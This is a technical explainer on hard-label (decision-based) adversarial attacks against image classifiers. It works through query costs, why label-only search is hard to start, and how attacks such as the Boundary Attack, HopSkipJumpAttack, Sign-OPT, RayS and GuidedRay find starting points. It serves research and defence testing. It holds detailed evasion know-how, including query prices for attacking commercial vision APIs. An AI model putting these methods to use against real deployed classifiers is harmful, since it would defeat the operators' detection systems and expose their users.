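# Hard-label black-box adversarial attacks: why the search is hard to start and how starting points are found

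## What the attacker sees and how the attack is built

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "panda" or "tiger cat". An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. They added noise too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, changed its label to "gibbon". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as an evasion attack because the attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the trained model.

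A hard-label attack, which much of the literature calls decision-based, tries to produce an adversarial example when the attacker can see only the label the model returns for each input. This makes the search hard to start, because most small changes to a picture don't change its label.

Mathematically, an image is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments use four public datasets. MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so $n = 784$. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in 10 classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so $n = 3{,}072$. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, $n = 150{,}528$.

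### Gradients, scores and labels

Goodfellow and his co-authors had the whole network in front of them. They could compute the gradient of its loss, the loss being a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. For each of the $n$ input values, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

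$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss. An attacker with access to the network's internals, called white-box access, can compute all $n$ signs in a single backward pass.

An attacker without access to the network's internals may still receive its confidence scores, one number per class. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) calls this the soft-label setting. The attacker can use the scores to estimate the gradient numerically. To do this, the attacker queries the network once with an input value raised by a small $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$, then divides the difference between the two scores by $2h$. This takes two queries per input value, or 301,056 queries for the full gradient of an ImageNet picture. Methods that need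 fewer queries sample random directions instead.

In the standard hard-label setting, the attacker submits an input and gets back only the top label, with no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, 2026). *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also rules out access to the training data. Some attacks add a surrogate model that the attacker owns and can differentiate, but the standard threat model does not include one.

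In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder each loss of information makes an attack on a single ImageNet classifier. Every attack had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05.

| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
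| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The bottom row comes from 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others, and from an early label-only attack that later ones have greatly improved on. Still, with the same classifier and goal, removing the attacker's access to the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200.

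Real systems often return only a label. Google Photos, an example from Ilyas and colleagues, tags users' pictures without giving scores, and at the time Google's Cloud Vision service gave scores for only some of the top classes. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) tried their label-only method, the Boundary Attack, on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. Clarifai did return scores, but the experimenters gave the attack only the predicted name. The attack worked, though most of the perturbations were much larger than on ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

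Label-only optimisation is possible, but one study suggests that real attackers rarely use it. In the study, which NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run any optimisation.

These attacks are also useful for testing defences, because they expose those that merely hide the gradient. One example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, leaving the fast gradient sign method almost no gradient to use. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks and still found adversarial examples. The median squared perturbation was about a sixth larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and a little over twice as large for CIFAR-10.

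### Goals, distances and the problem to solve

The classifier is $f$, and $y = f(x)$ is the label it correctly gives the original image $x$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than $y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. The panda attack was untargeted because its formula pushes the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon".

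The adversarial region $O$ is the set of all inputs whose label meets the attacker's goal:

$$O = \begin{cases} \{x' : f(x') \neq y\} & \text{untargeted} \\ \{x' : f(x') = t\} & \text{targeted} \end{cases}$$

This definition does not depend on distance. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a picture of a tiger cat "dalmatian". An ordinary photograph of a dalmatian then lies in the adversarial region, even though the classifier labels it correctly. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the region from all other inputs.

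For the attacker's purpose, the answer to a query comes down to a yes or a no. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write it as a function $\phi(x')$ that equals $1$ inside the adversarial region and $-1$ elsewhere. It is the sign of a hidden margin. In the targeted case the margin is the score of $t$ minus the highest score of any other label:

$$\phi(x') = \mathrm{sign}\Big(F_t(x') - \max_{c \neq t} F_c(x')\Big)$$

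where $F_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The margin can shrink or grow a little with every change to the image, and an attacker with scores can watch it do so. A hard-label attacker sees only whether it is positive. With that, the whole task fits on one line:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x') = 1$$

Among all the inputs that get the wanted label, find the one nearest to the original.

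"Nearest" depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The same shift in an ImageNet picture gives the same ℓ∞ distance but an ℓ2 distance of about 12, because there are more values to add up. An ℓ2 distance therefore means little without the image size.

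Many attacks search over directions instead of points. Take a direction $\theta$ whose length is one in the chosen distance, and go outwards from the original along it. The ray distance is how far one must go before the label meets the goal:

$$g(\theta) = \inf\{\, r > 0 : \phi(x + r\theta) = 1 \,\}$$

If the ray never enters the adversarial region, the ray distance $g(\theta)$ is $+\infty$. The direction with the smallest ray distance leads to the nearest adversarial example, so the attacker can find that example by minimising $g$. For ℓ∞ attacks, Yuan and colleagues restrict the search to sign directions, where every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the perturbation $r\theta$ changes every pixel value by exactly $r$.

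### Budgets and measures

A query submits one input to the model and returns a label. The query budget $Q$ is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one image. Attacks have this limit for practical reasons. Chen and colleagues note that Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and that an operator may treat many similar images as fraud. Ilyas and colleagues quote a Clarifai price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At those rates, the 2.7 million queries of their label-only attack would take 25 hours and cost about $6,500 for one image, while 25,000 queries would take 14 minutes and cost $54.

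Chen and colleagues set their limit at 25,000 queries in 2019. Yuan and colleagues, in 2026, compare attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. Nearly all of this work counts every query equally. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) instead design attacks that minimise a weighted total in which some kinds of query count for more than others. They report improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

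Researchers report results in two main ways. One is the median distance between the original and the adversarial image after a fixed number of queries. On a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJumpAttack, the method of Chen and colleagues, reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 untargeted queries, which averages out at under 3 of the 255 steps per pixel value. The Boundary Attack stood at 2.78 at the same point. (Brendel and colleagues square the distance and divide it by $n$ before taking the median, so their published figures look far smaller and do not compare directly.)

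The other measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of images for which the attack gets within a stated perturbation limit before the budget runs out. With 1,000 untargeted queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on around 70% of CIFAR-10 images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

A median does not show how badly the attack did on the worse half of the images. A success rate includes the failures, but it counts an attack that just missed the limit the same as one that never found the wanted label. It can also change a lot depending on the limit chosen.

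The attacker's goal matters at least as much as the measure. On an ImageNet network, again after 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median ℓ2 distance was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones. These are roughly 6 and 47 steps per pixel value, and anyone would notice the targeted change. NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but these figures suggest that this applies mainly to untargeted attacks.

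### From a large perturbation to a small one

The fast gradient sign method starts at the original image and moves outwards until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues say the principle behind their Boundary Attack "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks". The attack begins with a perturbation so large that the label already meets the goal, then gradually shrinks it, moving along the decision boundary and discarding any step that loses the label.

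One demonstration started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved it closer to the original, a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, to human eyes the picture showed only the cat, but the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

This order is now standard. Ilyas and colleagues begin their label-only attack with an image of the target class, and HopSkipJumpAttack needs an input with $\phi = 1$ before it can start. The order suits an attacker who sees only labels, because nearby inputs get different labels only close to the boundary.

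Brendel and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker already knows at least one perturbation, "however large", that fools the model, and they considered finding one trivial in most cases. Yuan and colleagues treat this search as a separate stage. Initialisation looks for any direction with a finite ray distance, and refinement then shortens that distance. Both stages share the budget $Q$, and a run succeeds only if the final ray distance is within the perturbation limit.

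A few hundred queries for initialisation hardly mattered when an attack could use a million, but they may take up all of a 500-query budget. Yuan and colleagues call finding a first targeted direction a major bottleneck, a claim specifically about sign directions. An attacker who can start from any point and has an image of the target class needs only one query to get a starting point, though it is probably far from the original image.

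## Why labels give no direction at the start

A hard-label attacker who starts from the original image and tries small changes gets the original label back every time, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified.

### A function without a slope

The label function $\phi$ equals $-1$ at the original image and at every point around it, out to the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker puts $\phi$ into the numerical gradient estimate that works for scores:

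$$\frac{\phi(x+he_i)-\phi(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that changes only the $i$-th value, and $h$ is the size of the change. Unless the boundary passes between the two points, both queries return the same label and the fraction is zero. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker makes 6,144 queries and gets 3,072 zeros. Reducing $h$ usually makes a numerical gradient more accurate, but here it makes the boundary less likely to pass between the points. If the boundary does pass between them, the fraction is $1/h$ or $-1/h$. Its size depends on the attacker's choice of $h$, not on how steeply the scores change.

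Rewriting the attack as a loss to minimise runs into the same problem. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, took the Carlini–Wagner loss, which white-box attacks minimise. It is essentially the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. For a small three-layer network they plotted the loss twice, once computed from scores and once from labels alone. The first plot is a continuous surface that an optimiser can descend. The second is a step, flat on both sides. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the targeted version as a formula. Let $I_j(x')$ be 1 if the model labels $x'$ as $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then the loss is

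$$L(x') = \max_{j \neq t} I_j(x') - I_t(x')$$

and it has only two possible values, $-1$ when the label is $t$ and $1$ when it is anything else. Minimising such a function means searching for the right combination of pixel changes, with no sign of progress along the way. Cheng and his co-authors call this almost impossible in so many dimensions.

Scores reveal changes too small to alter the label. Suppose the nearest part of the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from the original image, and the margin between the top two scores is proportional to the distance from the boundary. If the attacker moves the image 0.01 straight towards the boundary, the margin shrinks by 5%, which an attacker with scores can see. The label stays the same for nineteen such steps. Even a step of 0.01 in a random direction changes the margin by about 0.09%, which the attacker can detect with two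 queries if the service reports enough decimal places. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that a score query returns far more information than a label query, so score-based attackers can use a much wider range of optimisation methods.

### How far random noise has to go

Without a slope to follow, the attacker can still guess. The simplest guess is random noise, and if the decision boundary is flat, we can calculate how often it works.

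Let $r$ be the distance from the original to the boundary, and let $w$ be the unit vector that points straight at it. The attacker adds noise of ℓ2 length $\rho$ in a random direction $u$, also of length one. The image crosses the boundary if the part of the noise that points along $w$ is at least $r$, that is, if $\rho\,(w \cdot u) \geq r$. The squares of the $n$ components of $u$ add up to 1, so a typical component has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is large, $w \cdot u$ follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance of crossing is therefore

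$$P(\text{cross}) \approx P\!\left(Z > \frac{\sqrt{n}\; r}{\rho}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

The table gives an illustrative calculation for CIFAR-10, where $n = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, using $r = 0.2$. That distance is realistic because HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distance of 0.21 on a CIFAR-10 network after 5,000 untargeted queries. The last column gives the information in each answer, which the next part explains.

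| Noise length $\rho$ | Typical change per pixel value, in steps of 255 | Chance that the label changes | Information per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | below $10^{-28}$ | below $10^{-26}$ bits |
| 5 | 23 | about 1% | 0.10 bits |
| 11.1 | 51 | about 16% | 0.63 bits |

Random noise of length 1 is five times as long as the distance to the boundary, but it almost never crosses the boundary because nearly all of its length runs parallel to it. The component pointing toward the boundary is typically 1/55 of the total length, or 0.018, and the attacker needs 0.2. For this component to typically reach 0.2, the noise needs a length of $\sqrt{n}\,r = 11.1$, which changes each pixel value by about 51 steps. An adversarial example that goes straight to the boundary changes each value by less than one step on average. On ImageNet, $\sqrt{n}$ is 388, so the ratio between the length needed in a random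 direction and the length needed in the best direction is seven times as large.

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to choose the size of the random steps near the boundary. With $c = \sqrt{n-2}\;r/\rho$, the chance of crossing is at most $(2/c)\,e^{-c^2/2}$. For noise of length 1, this bound is $4 \times 10^{-28}$, in line with the first row.

### Where real boundaries differ

Real decision boundaries are curved, and there are many of them, so the calculation is more reliable for some rows of the table than for others.

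The most direct theoretical support comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that random noise must be roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes the label, provided the boundary's curvature is small enough. If one instead searches for the smallest combination of $m$ random directions that changes the label, the factor falls to $\sqrt{n/m}$, which should be 10 when $m$ is 1% of $n$.

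The prediction was close on real networks. Fawzi and his co-authors averaged over 1,000 images for each network. When they limited the perturbation to 1% of the dimensions, its required length was 1.10 times the prediction for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for the ImageNet network VGG-19. However, 1% of CIFAR-10's dimensions is about 31 directions, and they searched for the best combination of these, which a hard-label attacker can't do at the start. For a single random direction, they showed only one example, a picture of a cauliflower that the network labeled "artichoke" after they added clearly visible noise.

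Their theorem doesn't settle the single-direction case for real networks either. It measures curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For one random direction on CIFAR-10, the theorem applies only if the ball's radius is at least 15,360 times $r$, or 3,072 when $r = 0.2$. No two CIFAR-10 images can be more than about 55 apart, so this condition nearly requires a flat boundary. The $\sqrt{n}$ factor may well hold under weaker conditions, but the evidence for that has to be experimental.

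Some of that evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), which compares how often Gaussian noise makes the model err on each image with how far away the nearest error lies. For a linear model, the error rate determines the distance. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. This comes from solving the formula above for distance, with a noise length of about $0.1\sqrt{n}$. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction, even though the networks were not linear.

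This supports the middle row, where errors are common enough to count. Nobody can check a probability of $10^{-28}$ by experiment, and a small pocket of errors close to the image would make it far larger, so it is safer to read the first row as "never, within any realistic query budget".

Curvature in the decision boundary can help the attacker. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes slices through the boundary that range from mostly flat to highly curved, although in most random slices the boundary lies far from the image. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that a flat model of the boundary only partly explained why one fixed perturbation can change the labels of many images, and that curvature explained much of the rest. Some directions therefore reach the boundary sooner than random ones, and do so for many images, but a uniformly random guess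 has almost no chance of finding one.

The last row is the least reliable. Several wrong labels mean several boundaries to cross, which raises the chance of an untargeted success. Pixel values also stop at 0 and 1, so strong noise gets cut off. Once noise changes every value by 50 steps or more, the label may depend less on the part of the boundary nearest the original than on how the model labels noisy pictures in general. The flat model limits the chance of crossing to 50%, because half of all directions point away from the boundary, but the chance can be higher in real networks.

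### What one answer is worth

Information theory gives another way to describe the problem. If a query has probability $p$ of returning a "yes", meaning that the input lies in the adversarial region, then the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $p = 1/2$, when the attacker has no idea which answer will come. When the attacker can predict the answer, the query is wasted. At a noise length of 1, all 25,000 queries of a generous budget together would yield less than $10^{-21}$ bits.

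If the attacker uses which wrong label comes back, a query can give more information than a yes or no. With ten classes, the label could in principle carry up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. But the attacker gains nothing from this while every query returns the original label.

An attacker can estimate a slope by averaging labels over noisy copies of the image, but this takes many queries. The share of copies that change label rises smoothly as the image approaches the boundary, so the attacker could estimate this share at two points and move towards the higher one. In the example, with noise of length 5, moving the image 0.01 straight towards the boundary raises the share from 1.33% to 1.76%. To detect that difference at twice its sampling error, the attacker needs about 6,600 queries at each point, whereas a score-based attacker needs one. The hard-label attacker would also have to know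 in advance that this was the direction to test.

According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, the basic difficulty of hard-label attacks is that the label typically changes only near the boundary, so the search must stay in that narrow region. Initialisation brings the search to a point in this region where $p$ is near one half and each query gives close to one bit of information.

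How hard it is to find a starting point depends on how close it has to be. If any wrong label will do and the distance doesn't matter, the attacker can add more noise. In the flat model, noise of length 11.1 succeeds after about 6 tries on average, and noise of length 5 after about 75. At length 1, the expected number of tries exceeds $10^{28}$. A distant starting point takes few tries to find, but refinement then has to remove nearly all of its perturbation.

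### Guessing signs at random

For ℓ∞ attacks the natural guess is a random sign direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes a theorem about how many such guesses are enough to find one that roughly agrees with the gradient of the loss. It measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the attacker wants a cosine of at least $\zeta$ and accepts a probability $\delta$ of failing. Then it is enough to draw $m$ random sign vectors, where

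$$m \geq -(\ln \delta)\, e^{C n \zeta^2}$$

and $C$ is a constant of at least 1.

For CIFAR-10, with $C = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, the right-hand side is $0.693 \times e^{30.72}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ vectors. In the flat model, if the gradient points straight at the boundary, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 meets the boundary at ten times the shortest distance. With $r = 0.2$, that distance is 2, which for a sign direction means changing each pixel value by about 9 of its 255 steps. The usual limit is 8, so a single guess with a cosine of 0.1 would nearly complete the attack.

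The figure of 15 trillion overstates the difficulty. The theorem gives a sufficient number of guesses, and the attacker may need far fewer. Its proof also drops a factor of one half from the exponent in the last step. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, the normal approximation used above gives each random sign vector a chance of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of reaching a cosine of 0.1, so an even chance of finding one takes about 47 million vectors. This is still thousands of times any budget in use, so blind guessing still won't work.

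The same paper argues that, despite its bound, attacks don't need close agreement with the gradient. It cites experiments in which getting the signs right for the 20–30% of pixel values with the largest gradients was enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is useful for refinement, but it doesn't make random guessing easier, because if 20% of the signs are right and the rest are random, the cosine with the full set of gradient signs is about 0.2, twice the value in the example. An attack reaches that level by testing groups of pixels and keeping the changes that help, which requires a way to tell which changes help.

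### Finding the boundary from one adversarial input

A single adversarial input supplies it. Call this input $\tilde{x}$, and consider the blends of it with the original:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\tilde{x}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the answer is no, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is yes, so the line must cross the boundary somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the answer is yes, the crossing lies in the half nearer the original, and if it is no, in the other half. The attacker then queries the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each query gives a full bit of information because the attacker has no reason to expect the crossing in one half more than in the other.

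For ℓ2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop the search when the remaining interval is at most $n^{-3/2}$ of the whole line, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. Each query halves the interval, so the search takes $\tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 n$ queries, rounded up, which is 18 for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. For ℓ∞ attacks, their threshold is $n^{-2}$, and the search takes 24 and 35 queries. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

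The attack needs this much precision because it next takes small random steps from the boundary point to estimate which way the boundary faces. If the starting point was a distance $D$ from the original, each step has length $D/n$, and by the noise calculation only about $D/n^{3/2}$ of it points towards or away from the boundary. If the point were further from the boundary than that, most steps would leave the label unchanged, and the labels would again give little indication of direction, as at the start of the search. At the chosen threshold, each random step has at least a 16% chance of changing the label if the boundary is flat, so each query gives at least 0.63 bits of information.

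The search uses about 5% of a 500-query budget on ImageNet, and HopSkipJumpAttack repeats it in every round. It finds only one crossing, which may not be the closest to the original if the line enters and leaves the adversarial region several times.

### A number to compare

Binary search can also measure the ray distance $g(\theta)$, which Cheng and colleagues proposed minimising in place of the step-shaped loss. The labels are as coarse as before, but $g$ is a number that usually changes only a little when the ray turns slightly.

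For a flat boundary it has a simple formula. If $\theta$ has length one, then

$$g(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r}{w \cdot \theta} & \text{if } w \cdot \theta > 0 \\[2ex] +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $r = 0.2$, a direction whose cosine with $w$ is 0.10 has a ray distance of 2.00. Turning it slightly, to a cosine of 0.11, reduces the distance to 1.82. The attacker can measure both distances using labels alone and keep the better direction.

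To measure $g$ along a new ray, Cheng and his co-authors first move outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then run a binary search inside the last step. If the crossing lies at 11.1 and the steps have length 0.5, the stepping takes 23 queries, and the binary search takes 9 more to locate the crossing to within 0.001. Stepping outwards reduces the risk of missing an earlier crossing, although it can still miss a part of the adversarial region thinner than one step. Later measurements take fewer queries because a slightly turned ray should have nearly the same ray distance. The attacker starts from the old value, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, then searches within that interval.

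An attacker who knows the distance to the adversarial region along one ray can compare a new ray with it using a single query, made at the same distance along the new ray. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortcut, which comes from an earlier attack called Sign-OPT. If the queried point is adversarial, the new ray reaches the region at that distance or sooner. If it isn't, the new ray usually has further to go, although it may have passed through a thin part of the region and come out again. On a flat boundary, about half of all small random turns shorten the ray, so this query also gives about one bit of information.

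All of this requires a starting point. If a ray never reaches the adversarial region, $g$ is infinite for that direction, and turning the ray slightly usually leaves it infinite. Across these directions $g$ is as flat as the label function, so the attacker can't compare values to decide which way to turn and has to find a ray that reaches the region by some other means.

### Why one particular label is harder to reach

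Since an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, the untargeted distance along a given ray is the smallest of the targeted ones:

$$g_{\text{untargeted}}(\theta) = \min_{t \neq y}\; g_t(\theta)$$

The distance along a ray to the first wrong label is never larger than the distance to a particular target label, and it is finite whenever the ray reaches any wrong label. A ray can pass through two or three other classes without ever entering the one the attacker wants.

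Suppose random noise produces a wrong label 16% of the time. With ten classes, each of the nine wrong labels comes up 1.8% of the time on average, or once in about 57 tries. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the same 16% rate, each wrong label comes up on average once in about 6,300 tries, which is more than most current query budgets. If some labels come up more often than average, others are rarer still.

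The target class may also share no boundary with the original class, in which case the attacker can reach it only by passing through a third class. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem therefore excludes classes whose boundary with the original class is missing or very distant, but a targeted attacker may be trying to reach one of those classes.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of classes itself affects how hard an attack is. The researchers trained the same type of 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.56 for untargeted attacks and 2.53 for targeted ones, a ratio of about 4.5. On CIFAR-100, the medians were 0.20 and 6.12, a ratio of about 30. Untargeted attacks were easier on the dataset with more classes, while targeted attacks were harder.

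The starting points also differed, which confounds the comparison. The untargeted runs began with the original image blended with just enough random noise to change its label, while the targeted runs began with a randomly chosen image of the target class. Chen and his co-authors think this explains part of the gap, because an arbitrary image of the target class may lead the attack into a bad local minimum, where every small step makes the perturbation larger even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. They left finding a systematic way to choose better starting points to future work.

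## Starting points when any wrong label will do

An untargeted attacker can start from any input that the classifier labels wrongly, so finding one is rarely difficult. Starting points differ in how many queries they take to find and how far from the original image the attack begins. The simplest is pure noise, which requires no assumptions about the image or the model. The most elaborate is based on the assumption that classifiers are most sensitive to the kinds of pattern that vary most within the image.

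### Noise images and noisy blends

To find a starting point for the Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random from the full range, without using the original picture, and submit the result. If the model gives it any label other than $y$, the attack starts there. Otherwise, they draw another image.

An attacker who tries random noise images until one gets a label other than the original's needs $1/p$ queries on average, where $p$ is the share of noise images that get such a label. This share depends on the original's class. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of noise images "jellyfish". An attacker with a picture of a tiger cat will almost always succeed on the first query, but one with a picture of a jellyfish will need about 100 queries on average. If the classifier labelled all noise "jellyfish", this method would never work for jellyfish pictures.

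The noise image is also far from the original. For a pixel value $x_i$, the average squared change is $\tfrac{1}{12} + (x_i - \tfrac12)^2$, so the ℓ2 distance lies between about $\sqrt{n/12}$ and $\sqrt{n/3}$. That is 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and 112 to 224 on ImageNet. Moving back towards the original until the label is about to change removes some, but not most, of this distance. Brendel and colleagues note that a search along one random line gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of typical gradient attacks. They also describe their attack as "very stable against the choice of the initial point", but that refers to the final perturbation, not the one after a few hundred queries.

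HopSkipJumpAttack instead blends the original with a noise image, gradually raising the noise image's weight $\alpha$ until the label changes. Chen and colleagues took this procedure from Foolbox, a software library of attacks, where it was the default start for the Boundary Attack. With steps of 0.05, the procedure takes at most 20 queries for each noise image. If neither the blends nor the noise image itself gets a wrong label, the attacker has to draw new noise.

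Blending works outwards from the original, so it stops near the first label change on the line, while a binary search from the far end may settle on a later one. Blending also fades the picture towards mid-grey, the average of the noise, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the picture has lost half its contrast. This fading may change the label sooner, but the flat-boundary calculation for random noise leaves it out.

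One sentence in the algorithm section of the HopSkipJumpAttack paper swaps the two starting points, giving the untargeted attack an image of the target class and the targeted attack a misclassified blend. The experimental section correctly uses the blend for untargeted attacks, which have no target class.

In those experiments, every untargeted attack started from a noisy blend, so the differences in their results came from refinement. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the median ℓ2 distance was 36.9 for the Boundary Attack, 33.6 for Opt (Cheng et al.'s ray-distance attack) and 9.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

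### The best of many random directions

Opt and its successor Sign-OPT normally choose their own starting direction by drawing many random directions, measuring the ray distance $g$ along each, and keeping the one with the smallest $g$. This assumes only that $g$ is smaller in some directions than in others, which is true even when the boundary is flat.

The flat model shows how much the extra draws are worth. The best of $k$ directions has a cosine of about $m_k/\sqrt{n}$ with the shortest way to the boundary, where $m_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ standard normal draws. The smallest ray distance is then about

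$$g_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{m_k}$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, where the boundary is at a distance of $r = 0.2$, the best of 10 directions has a ray distance of about 7.2, the best of 100 about 4.4 and the best of 1,000 about 3.4. Trying 1,000 directions instead of 100 therefore reduces the starting distance by less than a quarter.

One query is enough to check whether a direction beats the best distance so far, and only the directions that do need a binary search. On average, about five of 100 random directions set a new record, and seven or eight of 1,000 do. With ten queries for each binary search, 100 directions take about 150 queries and 1,000 take about 1,075. The start fails only if none of the directions reaches the adversarial region. In the flat model half of them do, so the number of queries is a greater problem than failure. Even 100 directions use 30% of a 500-query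 budget.

Yuan and colleagues ran untargeted tests of Sign-OPT that allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. It succeeded on 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images after 500 queries and 6.1% after 5,000. On ImageNet it reached 4.7% and 7.8%. These low rates are weak evidence about its start, because Sign-OPT typically uses 200 random directions for each estimate of which way to turn the ray. A 500-query run therefore allows perhaps one estimate after the start, and the low rates at 5,000 queries suggest that refinement is slow.

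### Making every pixel brighter

RayS, an ℓ∞ attack that searches among sign directions, starts with the direction in which every entry is $+1$ and draws nothing at random. ADBA, a later attack based on RayS, starts with the same direction. Moving a distance $r$ in this direction adds $r$ to every pixel value, which makes the picture brighter. Attacks normally cut values off at 1, so at $r = 1$ the picture is completely white, whatever it showed before.

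If the classifier gives a white picture any label other than $y$, the ray reaches the adversarial region. One query at $r = 1$, where the picture is white, checks this, and about ten more locate the boundary to within 0.001 in $r$. The start can fail only when the white picture gets the original label, as it might if the original shows something pale and featureless. Even then, a half-brightened version of the original may get a wrong label.

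The attack can continue after a failure. In the version of RayS that Yuan and colleagues describe, the search can begin with an infinite ray distance, and its first move flips all the signs, so the attack darkens the picture towards black instead. Failures seem to be uncommon in untargeted attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that, in a test on 200 ImageNet pictures, both RayS and ADBA found an adversarial version of every picture within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 in 5,000 queries, so both must have found a starting point for each one.

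### Random signs with a quick test

The untargeted version of GuidedRay, the attack of Yuan and colleagues, looks for a better starting direction than uniform brightening (the all-ones direction). It adds Gaussian noise to the original and keeps only the sign of each change. It then tests that sign direction with one query, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the noisy picture. If the label is wrong, the attack accepts the direction and measures its ray distance. If not, it tries new noise, and after 50 failures it falls back on uniform brightening.

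Gaussian noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so these are essentially random sign directions. The test radius is roughly the standard deviation of the noise, so more noise makes each test more likely to pass but can put the starting point farther from the original image. In the flat CIFAR-10 example, a test with a standard deviation of 0.09 passes 1.3% of the time, and 50 tests find a direction about half the time. At 0.2, a test passes 16% of the time and 50 tests almost always find a direction, but the starting point may be more than twice as far away.

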